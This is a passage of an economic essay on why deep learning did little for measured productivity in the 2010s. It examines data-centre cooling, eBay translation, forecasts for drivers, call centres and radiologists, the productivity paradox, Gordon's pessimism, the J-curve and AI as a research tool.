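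Brynjolfsson and colleagues name online advertising and automated financial trading as two of the most profitable uses of AI up to 2017, and say both have "many zero-sum aspects". Companies chose to predict which advert someone will click because that was the most valuable problem to them, but Bresnahan told the 2024 panel that he would not have tackled it first if the aim were economic growth.

This is only partly a reason to discount the gains. Some adverts lead people to things they would not otherwise have found, and advertising also pays for free search, maps and video, little of whose value is counted in output figures. But the revenue of Google and Facebook is a poor guide to how much richer deep learning made everyone else.

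### Cooling data centres

DeepMind's work on data centres is a clearer case, because using less electricity for the same computing is a real saving. Evans and Gao (2016) describe in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* how the company trained deep neural networks on records from thousands of sensors, including temperatures and pump speeds. One group of networks predicted energy efficiency, and two more predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system would not recommend anything unsafe. The engineers then switched the recommendations on and off in a working data centre, and cooling used 40 percent less energy with them on.

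The effect on the total electricity bill was much smaller. For every 100 units of energy that went to computers, Google's data centres then used an average of about 12 more on cooling, electrical losses and other overheads. Evans and Gao report that the overhead fell by 15 percent. At an average site, that would reduce the 12 units to 10.2 and the total from 112 to 110.2, a saving of 1.6 percent.

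The first version only gave advice, and data-centre staff told DeepMind that carrying it out took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google then let the system control the cooling directly at several sites. The system chose new settings every five minutes, and local equipment checked them against its own safety limits. Cooling was 12 percent more efficient at launch than in the past, and about 30 percent more efficient nine months later. The engineers had restricted the system to a narrow range of settings, which may explain why the saving was below 40 percent.

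Energy savings were smaller outside Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports trials with the building-management company Trane that saved about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other. The sites were a university campus and a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Demand for cooling at such sites changes as people come and go. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

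Even a 40 percent cut in cooling costs at every American data centre would have been too small to notice in national figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put those costs at about $2 billion a year in 2017, so the cut would have saved $800 million, or about 0.004 percent of the country's output.

Google also has little left to save. Its *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives an average ratio of 1.09 for 2024, compared with 1.56 for the industry, and Google reports the same 1.09 for 2025. PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%* reports that the electricity demand of Google's data centres rose by 37 percent in 2025. At that pace, less than three weeks of growth would offset a 1.6 percent saving.

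### Translating eBay listings

A study of eBay is often cited as proof that AI was already raising trade in the 2010s. In 2014 eBay introduced its own translation system, which let people in Latin America search and read listings in their own language. In *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu compared the change in American sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America with the change in their exports to countries the system did not affect. If exports to Latin America had risen by 20 percent, for example, and exports elsewhere by 8 percent, the estimated effect would have been 1.20 ÷ 1.08, or an increase of about 11 percent. This method removes growth that would have happened anyway, provided exports to both groups of countries would otherwise have followed the same trend.

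The published estimate is a 10.9 percent increase in exports, down from 17.5 percent in a 2018 working paper. Gains were larger for listings with more words in the title, where translation matters more, which supports the explanation that translation caused the increase. In MIT's *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, one of the researchers compares the effect to making the world 26 percent smaller. That figure implies that trade on eBay falls by only about a third of a percent for each extra percent of distance. Most studies of ordinary trade find a fall closer to 1 percent, and at that rate the same gain would be like shrinking the world by about a tenth.

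But the translation system used statistical machine learning, not deep learning. In *Machine Translation for Global E-Commerce on eBay*, eBay employees Guha and Heger (2014) report that it used Moses, a free program that learns from existing translations how likely one phrase is to correspond to another, then looks for the most probable combination of phrases. They also report that unsuccessful searches fell by 45 percent, partly because the in-house system was fast enough for a busy website.

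The study is therefore good evidence that cheap translation increases trade on a large online marketplace. Neural translation was usually more accurate, so it may have increased trade further. But the extra effect could be much smaller than 10.9 percent, because the older method had already made most listings understandable.

### A calculation about drivers

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, whose productivity paper cites DeepMind's cooling result, also estimated how much autonomous vehicles might raise labour productivity. In 2016 American private industry employed 122 million workers outside farming, of whom 3.5 million drove lorries, taxis, buses and other vehicles. If autonomous vehicles reduced the number of drivers needed to 1.5 million, 120 million workers could produce what 122 million had produced before. Labour productivity would rise by 1.7 percent (122 ÷ 120 = 1.017), or 0.17 percentage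 points a year over ten years. They offered this as a plausible scenario, not a forecast with a deadline.

The calculation holds output constant and doesn't account for what the former drivers do next, or for any workers needed to clean, repair and supervise the driverless vehicles. The table varies these assumptions and measures output in units of what an average worker produces. The figure of 300,000 support workers is invented.

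| What happens to the 2 million former drivers | Output (millions) | Workers (millions) | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stop working | 122 | 120 | 1.7% |
| They stop working, but the vehicles need 300,000 support workers | 122 | 120.3 | 1.4% |
| They find jobs of average productivity | 124 | 122 | 1.6% |
| They find jobs half as productive as average | 123 | 122 | 0.8% |

Productivity rises by 1.7 percent if the drivers stop working, but the country produces nothing extra. If they find average jobs instead, the productivity gain is almost the same and the country is richer. The calculation counts workers rather than hours, which may understate the saving because many lorry drivers work long weeks. But labour productivity does not account for the cost of the vehicles' sensors and computers, so the gain in total factor productivity would be smaller.

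Demand could also change the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in a footnote that if people buy little more of something when it becomes cheaper, spending shifts to industries where productivity grows more slowly, which slows national productivity growth. If people instead travel much more because trips are cheaper, output rises and fewer drivers lose their jobs.

### What happened to the drivers

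The economist Frank Levy, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, was more cautious. He expected the number of long-distance lorry drivers to grow by about 2 percent between 2014 and 2024, leaving about 55,000 fewer jobs than there would be without autonomous vehicles. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the closest official category, heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers, grew by almost a quarter, from about 1.8 million to 2.2 million, so even Levy's forecast was too low.

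Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. If a full-time taxi driver carries 80 fares a week, those rides equal the work of about 5,000 drivers. The scenario needed 2 million, or 400 times as many. Ten years from 2017 would end in 2027, so meeting that schedule would take extraordinary growth in the last year.

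Rare events were a large part of the difficulty with driverless cars. A car can handle almost everything on an ordinary street and still fail when a road worker waves it through a red light, and it needs a human driver if such failures are at all common. Safety is also slow to prove. US crashes kill about 1.26 people per 100 million vehicle miles. A company relying on fatal crashes alone would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its driverless fleet is no worse. Waymo's cars had covered roughly half that distance without a driver by late 2025. Less serious crashes are more frequent and can provide useful evidence sooner.

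One accident can also stop a company. In October 2023 a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding part of the video of the crash. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

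Regulation explains less of the delay for lorries. Texas passed a law allowing driverless vehicles in 2017, but the first regular driverless service with heavy lorries on American public roads, Aurora's freight route between Dallas and Houston, started only in 2025. Lorry drivers also inspect their vehicles, secure loads and deal with customers, so people still have to do the other work if a system only drives on motorways.

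### Call centres

About 2.2 million people worked in American call centres in 2015. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought speech recognition and question-answering software such as IBM's Watson could plausibly handle 60 to 70 percent of calls, because many callers ask the same few questions. If the number of call-centre workers fell by 60 percent, or 1.32 million, labour productivity would rise by a factor of 122 ÷ 120.68 = 1.011. They round this to 1 percent, again perhaps spread over ten years.

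The questionable step is assuming that automating a share of calls saves the same share of workers. If 60 of every 100 calls are routine and take 3 minutes each, and the other 40 take 10 minutes each, staff spend 180 minutes on the routine calls and 400 on the rest. Automating all the routine calls then saves 31 percent of their time, and the gain in national productivity falls to about 0.6 percent. The calculation also assumes that callers who get no answer from the machine don't ring back and ask for a person.

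Levy expected the number of customer service representatives, a broader group, to stay the same from 2014 to 2024, which would have been 260,000 fewer than the official projection. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.6 million of them in 2014 and 2.8 million in 2024, an increase of roughly 9 percent. These totals cannot isolate the effect of AI, because companies were also moving call centres abroad and customers were dealing with more companies online. But they rule out anything like a 60 percent cut by 2024.

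The systems of the 2010s could often transcribe speech correctly but not work out what a caller with an unusual request wanted. Even when they understood the request, many were not authorized to issue a refund or change a booking. Websites and apps were also taking over the simplest questions, which left human agents with the longer calls. Companies can also have to pay for a system's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said.

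Language-model assistants may still make the prediction come true, though later than expected. In September 2025 Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that AI had allowed the company to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells this kind of software, so it has a reason to stress its success. The payments company Klarna claimed in 2024 that its assistant did the work of 700 people, but it began hiring people for customer service again in 2025 because quality had suffered. In 2025 the Bureau projected that the number of customer service representatives would fall by only about 5 percent by 2034.

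### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, by 2021, though it might take ten.

The technical half of this prediction was partly right. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. On some well-defined tasks, such as finding certain cancers or bleeds, the best systems matched specialists. But most products detected only one or a few conditions, while a chest scan can show hundreds, many too rare to supply much training data. Accuracy also tended to fall when a hospital's scanners or patients differed from those in the training data.

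Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. The number of radiologists treating patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, rose from about 31,000 in 2014 to 36,000 in 2023. The Mayo Clinic, which uses many AI systems, had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2016. Radiology was short of staff by the time doctors who ignored Hinton's advice qualified.

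A study published in 2013 found that radiologists at three hospitals spent about 36 percent of their time reading images. The rest included supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and carrying out procedures. If software did all the reading and needed no checking, each radiologist could handle 1 ÷ (1 − 0.36) = 1.56 times as many patients. A 56 percent rise in demand would then keep all of them employed. Demand was rising, as populations aged and doctors ordered more scans.

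In practice, a radiologist usually did need to check the software's reading. Regulators cleared most of the products as aids to a doctor, and the radiologist who signed the report remained legally responsible for it. A radiologist who looks at every image as carefully as before saves no time, like the dermatologist in the first section who checked every verdict.

In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Breast-cancer screening somewhat supports that narrower claim. In many European countries two radiologists read each mammogram. In a Swedish trial of 80,000 women that began in 2021, software sorted the mammograms by risk, and most of the low-risk ones went to a single radiologist. The radiologists made 44 percent fewer readings and found at least as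 many cancers. The second reading of a low-risk mammogram is a self-contained task, like reading the amount on a cheque, so a hospital could drop it without changing the rest of the radiologist's job.

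## Why did productivity growth stay weak while deep learning advanced?

American productivity growth slowed about seven years before AlexNet and stayed slow while deep learning improved. Labour productivity grew by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half the 2.8 percent of 1995 to 2004. Economists call this a productivity paradox, as they did after Solow's remark about computers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered four explanations: people expected too much of the technology, the statistics missed its benefits, a few firms captured the gains or wasted them by fighting over them, or firms needed more time to put the technology to use. The need for time best explains why deep learning did so little for productivity in the 2010s, but it doesn't explain why growth had already slowed.

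### A slowdown that began before 2012

Productivity growth slowed in nearly every rich country at about the same time. It fell in 28 of the 29 countries besides the United States for which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had figures, and the average dropped from 2.3 to 1.1 percent a year. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) calculate in *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox* that annual American output would have been about $4.2 trillion higher by the end of 2019 if the country's productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate.

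The Great Recession did not start the slowdown. Even leaving out 2008 and 2009, growth fell in 28 of the 30 countries. The economist John Fernald dates the American slowdown to around 2004, according to Equitable Growth's *Productivity lost?*. He found that total factor productivity slowed mainly in industries that make information technology or use it heavily, and not in housing or finance, so the productivity boom from computers seems to have ended.

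Why growth fell after 2004 is therefore a separate question from why deep learning did not raise it again after 2012. Deep learning cannot have caused a fall that came before it, and explaining its slow start does not require explaining why the computer boom ended.

Some of the weakness may have had little to do with technology. The World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022) reports that American business productivity grew by only 1.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2019, the slowest decade since the Second World War. According to the research it describes, this was because firms had panicked in the recession and laid off too many people. As they rehired, hours rose quickly and output per hour grew slowly. The rehiring could have hidden a modest gain from deep learning, but it cannot explain weak growth before the recession.

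Firms also added less equipment. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Growth in labor productivity and its components*, extra capital contributed 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in 2000–10 and 0.8 points in 2010–20. Total factor productivity growth fell from 1.1 to 0.4 percent a year. How much of the slowdown is due to each depends on the years compared. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) compares 1995–2004 with 2004–15 and attributes 60 to 65 percent of the decline to total factor productivity.

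### Robert Gordon's case for false hopes

The simplest explanation is that the new technology was less important than its supporters thought. Robert Gordon makes the most thorough case for this. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018), he accepts that innovation is frenetic but doubts that it has much effect on productivity.

His argument starts with the half-century after 1920, when output per hour in the whole American economy grew by 2.8 percent a year. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern chemicals and antibiotics changed almost every part of life, and many of these changes could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a Boeing 707 and has not sped up much since.

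Computers had a narrower effect. Spreadsheets, word processors and electronic catalogues replaced typists, mechanical calculators and file cards, and most offices had made the change by 2006. Construction, mining, transport, education and health care changed much less. Gordon thinks this is why the computer boom lasted one decade while the earlier boom lasted five. Growth in output per hour fell to 1.0 percent a year in 2006–16.

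While productivity growth slowed, the number of patents the United States issued rose by 28 percent between 2006 and 2016, more than in the decade before. Gordon argues that important ideas now take far more researchers to find, so research activity is poor evidence of future growth. Americans' schooling also improved more slowly. Average years of education grew by 0.8 percent a year from 1915 to 1980 and by 0.3 percent afterwards. Better education added 0.41 percentage points a year to growth in 1960–80, but only 0.26 in 1980–2005.

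Gordon expected AI and robots to spread gradually. Factories had used robots since 1961, yet he hardly ever saw one in a shop, hotel or hospital. The winning robot in a 2015 contest took 45 minutes to climb steps, turn a valve and use a drill, which would take a person ten minutes at most.

The record of the 2010s supports much of this. As the previous section showed, drivers, call-centre workers and radiologists kept their jobs longer than forecasters expected, often because the software did only part of the work. Gordon's account of the computer boom also fits Fernald's finding that the slowdown was greatest in industries that made or relied on computers.

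The end of a boom explains the slowdown less well in other countries than in the United States. Output per hour in Western Europe grew by 2.7 percent a year in 1970–96, 1.5 percent in 1996–2006 and 0.6 percent in 2006–16. Europe never had an American-style boom, so the end of one cannot explain its slowdown. Gordon concedes that economists do not really understand why the timing differed.

Gordon's forecasts have been both too low and too high. He put trend productivity growth at 1.85 percent in 1999 and raised his estimate in steps to 2.5 percent in 2003, just before growth fell. In *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (2010), he predicted 1.7 percent a year for the whole economy in 2007–27. Growth in the first decade was well below that, so even the best-known pessimist was too optimistic. Growth would need to average about 2.4 percent in the second decade for the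 forecast to be right.

Gordon's argument about AI has held up worse than the rest of his case because it relies on what machines could not do in 2018. He wrote that driverless vehicles were not ready to replace taxi drivers, but several American cities now have driverless taxis, and language models came later still. "False hopes" can also refer to either the timing or the size of AI's effect. Anyone who expected AI to transform most industries by 2020 was wrong about the date, but a decade of low growth cannot show whether they were wrong about how large the change will eventually be.

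### Did the statistics miss the gains?

Productivity may have grown well without showing up in the output figures. These figures cover what people pay for, and much of what deep learning improved was free. People spend hours a day on phones, social networks and search engines that add little to measured output. Some companies also book profits abroad, which removes output from the American figures.

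Statistics have always missed some benefits, so these omissions can explain the slowdown only if they became larger after 2004. If statistics had missed one percentage point of growth a year both before and after 2004, true growth would have fallen from 3.8 percent to 2.3 percent, which is still a slowdown of 1.5 points.

The unmeasured benefits of free services would also have had to become enormous to explain the productivity slowdown. The $4.2 trillion shortfall in 2019 comes to nearly $13,000 for every American, including children, and few families would value free translation and better photo searches at anything like that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite four studies, each with different methods and data, that found mismeasurement was not the main cause of the slowdown. Free services are a good reason to think that output figures understate what deep learning did for people, but they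 are a poor explanation for weak productivity growth.

### Did a few firms keep the gains or waste them?

Deep learning may have produced real gains that went to a few companies, which then spent heavily on taking business from one another. The most obvious case is online advertising, as in the shoe shop example in the previous section.

Some indirect evidence supports this. The most productive firms pulled further ahead of average firms in the same industry, profit margins became more unequal, and the largest firms gained market share. But some of these changes began too early for deep learning to have caused them. One of the studies on profit margins that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite dates from 2008.

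Unequal productivity gains would still raise the national average. If firms with a fifth of the country's output became 3 percent more productive each year and nobody else improved, national productivity would rise by 0.6 percent a year. Wasteful competition would have to cancel almost all of that gain to keep it out of the national figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200,000 engineers entirely cancelled out each other's work, and that each could otherwise have produced three times as much as the average worker. In a private sector of 122 million workers, that would reduce output by about 0.5 percent in total, whereas the slowdown reduced it by 1.5 percent every year for more than a decade. Wasteful competition can help to explain why the most profitable uses of deep learning did so little for everyone else, but its effect is too small to explain the national slowdown.

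### Delays in putting the technology to use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the fourth explanation, in which the optimists are right about the technology and past productivity growth was as weak as the statistics show. A new technology takes time to raise productivity because firms have to buy enough of it to affect the national total, and they have to invent and install whatever makes it useful, as factory owners did with new layouts for electric motors.

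The first reason explains much of why AI had so little visible effect on productivity in the 2010s. In 2018, the firms that used AI employed only about 18 percent of American workers. If AI had made every one of those workers 5 percent more productive since 2012, national productivity would have been about 0.9 percent higher, or 0.15 percentage points a year over six years. A change that small would be hard to detect even if nothing else had affected productivity.

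Computers also took a long time to accumulate. Their share of business equipment doubled over ten years to about 5 percent, and did not level off until the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit.

Evidence for the second reason comes from individual firms. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that firms gained only a little from computers within a year of buying them, but the gains grew over longer periods and peaked after about seven years. Firms that installed software to manage a whole company's operations almost always spent several times more on training and redesigning procedures than on the hardware and software. Online shopping took even longer, because shops needed warehouses and delivery networks and customers had to change their habits. It made up 0.2 percent of American retail sales in 1999, when investors were already very excited about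 it, and was only approaching 10 percent nearly two decades later.

Many firms never complete the change. Managers skilled at the old way of working often cannot see the point of the new one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that American firms more than five years old together add little to productivity growth, because losses at some offset gains at others. New technology may therefore spread partly through older firms going out of business, which takes longer than retraining their staff.

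They also find a precedent for a second surge. American labour productivity growth sped up in 1915–24, slowed in 1924–32 and then reached 2.7 percent a year in 1933–40. The computer boom of 1995–2004 and the slowdown after it look similar so far. But one earlier case is weak evidence of a pattern, and its second surge came during the recovery from the Great Depression.

### The productivity J-curve

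Delay can also distort the statistics. Statisticians count an office built by a firm's own staff as output, but when staff redesign procedures, clean up data or train colleagues, statisticians usually record their wages as a cost and no output. This work also creates lasting assets, which economists call intangible capital.

For example, suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce £100,000 of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the work around a new AI system. The redesign costs £1 million a year and is worth the same amount. In year 4 the ten workers return to their old jobs, and the new procedures add £300,000 of output.

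| Year | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | True output | Measured growth | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10.0m | £0 | £10.0m | – | – |
| 2 | £9.0m | £1.0m | £10.0m | −10% | 0% |
| 3 | £9.0m | £1.0m | £10.0m | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | £10.3m | £0 | £10.3m | +14.4% | +3% |

The number of workers never changes, so labour productivity grows at the same rate as output. The figures understate this growth in year 2 and overstate it in year 4. The final improvement of £300,000 is a 15 percent return on £2 million of intangible capital, but statisticians have no record of that capital, so they would wrongly attribute the whole gain to total factor productivity. Plotted over time, the error dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a letter J.

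For the whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write the error in total factor productivity growth as:

measured growth − true growth = (hidden capital's share × its growth) − (hidden investment's share × its growth)

In year 2 of the numerical illustration, hidden capital earns income equal to 0.11 percent of measured output and grows by 320 percent, while hidden investment equals 0.22 percent of measured output and grows by 433 percent. Measured growth is therefore about 0.6 percentage points too low. By year 6, hidden capital earns income equal to 0.86 percent of measured output and is still growing by 30 percent, but hidden investment has begun to shrink, so measured growth is about 0.3 points too high. The error disappears once both stop growing.

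### What the adjusted figures show

To apply this to real data, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, needed a slightly different formula. Growth accounts usually treat whatever is left after wages as capital's share of income, which is wrong if some output is missing. Correcting for that, and assuming that hidden capital grows as fast as ordinary capital, gives:

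true growth = (1 − η) × measured growth + η × (growth of hidden investment − growth of capital)

Here η (eta) is hidden investment's share of true output. Suppose η is 5 percent, measured growth is 1 percent, hidden investment grows by 12 percent and capital grows by 3 percent. True growth is then 0.95 + 0.45 = 1.4 percent. If hidden investment grew only as fast as capital, true growth would be 0.95 percent, slightly below the measured 1 percent.

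Researchers can't observe hidden investment directly, so they infer it from the stock market. Earlier research had found that each dollar of a firm's computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of market value. The extra $11 presumably reflects things like training and better procedures that came with the computers. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of $4. The researchers use $10 for their main results and also try $5, $3 and $2.

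The adjustment covers intangible capital linked to spending on research and development, software, and computer hardware. It includes AI only where firms recorded it as one of these. The table gives total factor productivity growth in percent a year.

| | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1.63 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| Adjusted | 2.20 | 0.71 | 1.49 |

Counting hidden capital raises productivity growth both before and after the slowdown began, but it also makes the slowdown larger. Adjusted productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017, so much of the gap had opened before the slowdown began. Software accounts for most of the gap. In the late 1990s, software-related investment was growing so fast that the official figures understated annual productivity growth by as much as 1.25 percentage points.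 The understatement was close to zero in 2010 and about 0.3 points by the end of 2016.

The adjustment for 2005–17 would have to be nearly six times as large to remove the slowdown. That could happen only if each dollar of computer spending brought far more hidden investment after 2004 than before, but the calculation keeps that ratio constant. Using market value could also count market power as useful intangible capital, because investors pay more for a company that can charge high prices when it has few competitors.

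### Was AI already hiding growth?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also made a rougher calculation for AI. American output grew by 0.55 percentage points a year less in 2010–17 than in 2000–07, and 0.55 percent of output in 2017 was $107 billion. Companies had invested an estimated $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016, so each dollar would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment alongside it to account for the shortfall. That is well below the ratio for computers. They judged that AI might have begun to affect the figures by 2017 but was unlikely to explain much before then, because AI spending had been several times lower.

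Even this is probably too generous. In the example of the firm, measured output was £1 million too low in both year 2 and year 3, but measured growth was too low only in year 2. Similarly, a steady $107 billion a year of hidden investment would lower measured growth only in the year it began. To take 0.55 points off growth every year from 2010 to 2017, hidden AI investment would have had to rise by about $107 billion each year and reach about $750 billion, at least 19 times companies' recorded investment in AI.

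Slow adoption explains the AI paradox of the 2010s better than the J-curve, which accounts for little of it. Most firms had not started using deep learning, and those that did use it mostly did so for one step of their work.

### Could the delay explanation be proved wrong?

If an explanation predicts gains at some unspecified later date, no number of weak years can disprove it. Syverson (2026) writes that for other technologies the period of understated growth may have lasted well beyond a decade. Slow measured growth therefore doesn't prove that AI has no effect, even when many firms use it. Fast growth would also fit the explanation, as the return on earlier investment. The firm's accounts for year 2 would also have looked the same if the ten workers had produced nothing useful.

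Brynjolfsson made a public bet with Gordon that American productivity outside farming and government would grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. The bet is a fair test of their forecasts but a weaker test of the reasons behind them. Syverson notes that productivity growth has risen to about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, and that it picked up when AI investment was still small. Brynjolfsson could therefore win partly for reasons unrelated to AI. If he lost, a supporter of the delay explanation could still say that the gains would come in the 2030s.

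Comparing firms would be more informative. If AI follows the pattern of computers, firms that adopted deep learning in 2015–18 and reorganised around it should by now be clearly more productive than similar firms that did not. If they are not, waiting longer is unlikely to produce the gains. Early adopters were often better firms to begin with, so researchers would have to adjust for that.

If the J-curve explanation is right, the benefits of hidden capital should appear as total factor productivity growth, because hidden capital is not counted as an input. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the United States was moving into a "harvest phase", after labour productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, though he wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. But Luck reports in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that total factor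 productivity, adjusted to remove the effect of working people and machines harder, rose by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026. One year of a volatile series cannot refute the J-curve explanation, but several more such years would make that explanation hard to believe.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a technology is not a general-purpose technology if it does not lead firms to build valuable intangible capital. If researchers measure that value by share prices, however, a technology could pass this test because of a stock-market bubble. A test that is harder to pass by accident is whether productivity surges after AI investment levels off. Unmeasured investment can hold down measured productivity growth only while it keeps rising quickly. After that, the capital it created has to start adding to measured output. If AI spending stopped growing and no productivity surge followed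 within about ten years, the most reasonable conclusion would be that much of the money had been wasted. That test has not yet begun, since AI-related capital spending is expected to exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026.

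## Has deep learning changed how research is done?

Deep learning has changed research a great deal in a few fields. Biologists can look up a predicted shape for most known proteins, and in October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, all from one AI model. A tool that improves research can raise economic growth for much longer than one that improves production. But many scientists now have more ideas than they can test, and there is little sign yet that AI's discoveries have raised economic output.

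### A method of inventing

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred plants. He called the technique "the invention of a method of inventing" because breeders could use it to develop a suitable variety for each region. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) gives lenses as another example. Lenses were useful in spectacles, and they also let scientists build microscopes and telescopes to study things nobody had seen before.

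Economists often describe research with an equation like this:

new ideas per year = B × Kᵝ × Sᵞ × Aᶿ

K is the equipment that researchers use, S is their effort, A is the stock of existing ideas, and B is how effective research is. The exponents show how much each input matters. If θ is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the stock of ideas only doubles the number of new ones each year. New ideas then add a smaller and smaller percentage to the stock each year unless research keeps expanding.

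Suppose, with invented numbers, that θ is 0.5 and research expands just fast enough to keep ideas, and therefore productivity, growing by 1 percent a year. A production tool makes every worker 5 percent more productive and takes ten years to spread. A research tool raises B by 50 percent and has no other use. Either tool alone would raise productivity growth to about 1.5 percent at first.

| | Production tool | Research tool |
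|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Growth after 20 years | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Growth after 50 years | 1.0% | 1.35% |
| Productivity after 50 years, compared with no tool | 5% higher | 23% higher |

The research tool's effect on growth also fades, because the same number of new ideas is a smaller share of the stock of ideas as the stock grows, but this takes far longer.

Crafts argues that the Industrial Revolution mattered mainly because it brought a new method of invention, which sped up technological progress in the long run. Steam power added very little to growth before 1830. The new method was partly a way of organising people. A Hoover Institution essay based on work by W. Walker Hanlon describes the rise of the engineer as a professional inventor in this period. Crafts thinks AI could be the basis of another industrial revolution if it makes research and development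 more productive.

### Papers and patents up to 2015

Cockburn and colleagues argued that deep learning could be both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention, a rare combination. Industrial robots are neither, because they have a narrow range of uses and mostly make things people have already designed. Software for analysing brain scans changed neuroscience but has little use elsewhere.

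They used keywords to find 95,840 papers on AI from 1955 to 2015 and 13,615 American patents from 1990 to 2014. They sorted most of these into three fields: robotics, learning systems such as neural networks, and symbolic systems, in which programmers write rules for manipulating symbols.

After 2009, machine learning research shifted towards applications. The number of machine learning papers published outside computer science journals more than doubled in seven years, and by then they made up just under half of all AI papers. Robotics papers outside computer science also increased, but less steeply and for a shorter time, while research on symbolic AI stagnated. Machine learning gained most on robotics and symbolic AI in subjects such as medicine, radiology and economics.

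The pattern was weaker in the patents. Robotics accounted for 40 percent of them and learning for 28 percent, although learning patents picked up in the last few years.

This is good evidence that learning methods spread through the sciences, but it does not show that they made research more productive. A radiology paper about a network that reads scans may describe a new product rather than a new way of doing research. The learning category was broader than deep learning, and its rise began three years before AlexNet. Cockburn and colleagues called their findings preliminary. One of their main examples was Atomwise, a start-up that used neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs. Nobody had yet brought a drug to market with such methods.

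They also worried that scientists might come to rely on predictions without understanding the causes. A network trained on X-ray data might quickly find the double helix of DNA, but it would probably take a biologist to notice that this shape suggests how cells copy their genes.

### More computing for each researcher

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated how growth would change if other research came to depend on computing as much as AI research does. They collected data on 151 deep learning models from 2012 to 2021, tested on ImageNet or on the similar task of finding objects in photographs. For each model, they estimated the computing used in training and the skill of the team. To measure skill, they trained a neural network to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal from its authors' records.

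In the combined estimates, 1 percent more computing was associated with 0.145 to 0.176 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more skill with 0.278 to 0.298 percent. An efficient laboratory would divide its budget between the two in proportion to these figures. Using the lower figure for each, computing would take 0.145 ÷ (0.145 + 0.278) = 34 percent. Across all versions of the estimate, the share ranges from 29 to 44 percent. In most fields of American science and engineering, equipment takes between 3 and 20 percent.

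This matters because the number of researchers grows slowly, while firms can buy more computers whenever they can afford them. More ideas raise output, which pays for more computers, which help to produce more ideas. In the long run, growth settles at:

growth of ideas = growth of the labour force × (β + γ) ÷ (1 − β − θ)

Besiroglu and colleagues set γ at 0.4 and θ at 0.5, based on earlier research, and assume that the labour force grows by 1 percent a year. If equipment accounts for 6 percent of research budgets, β is 0.026 and productivity grows by 0.9 percent a year, while a share of 34 percent gives a β of 0.21 and growth of 2.1 percent. Their preferred range for growth is 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year, compared with an American average of 1.2 percent from 1948 to 2021. This gain in growth is permanent, unlike the gain from the research tool in the table.

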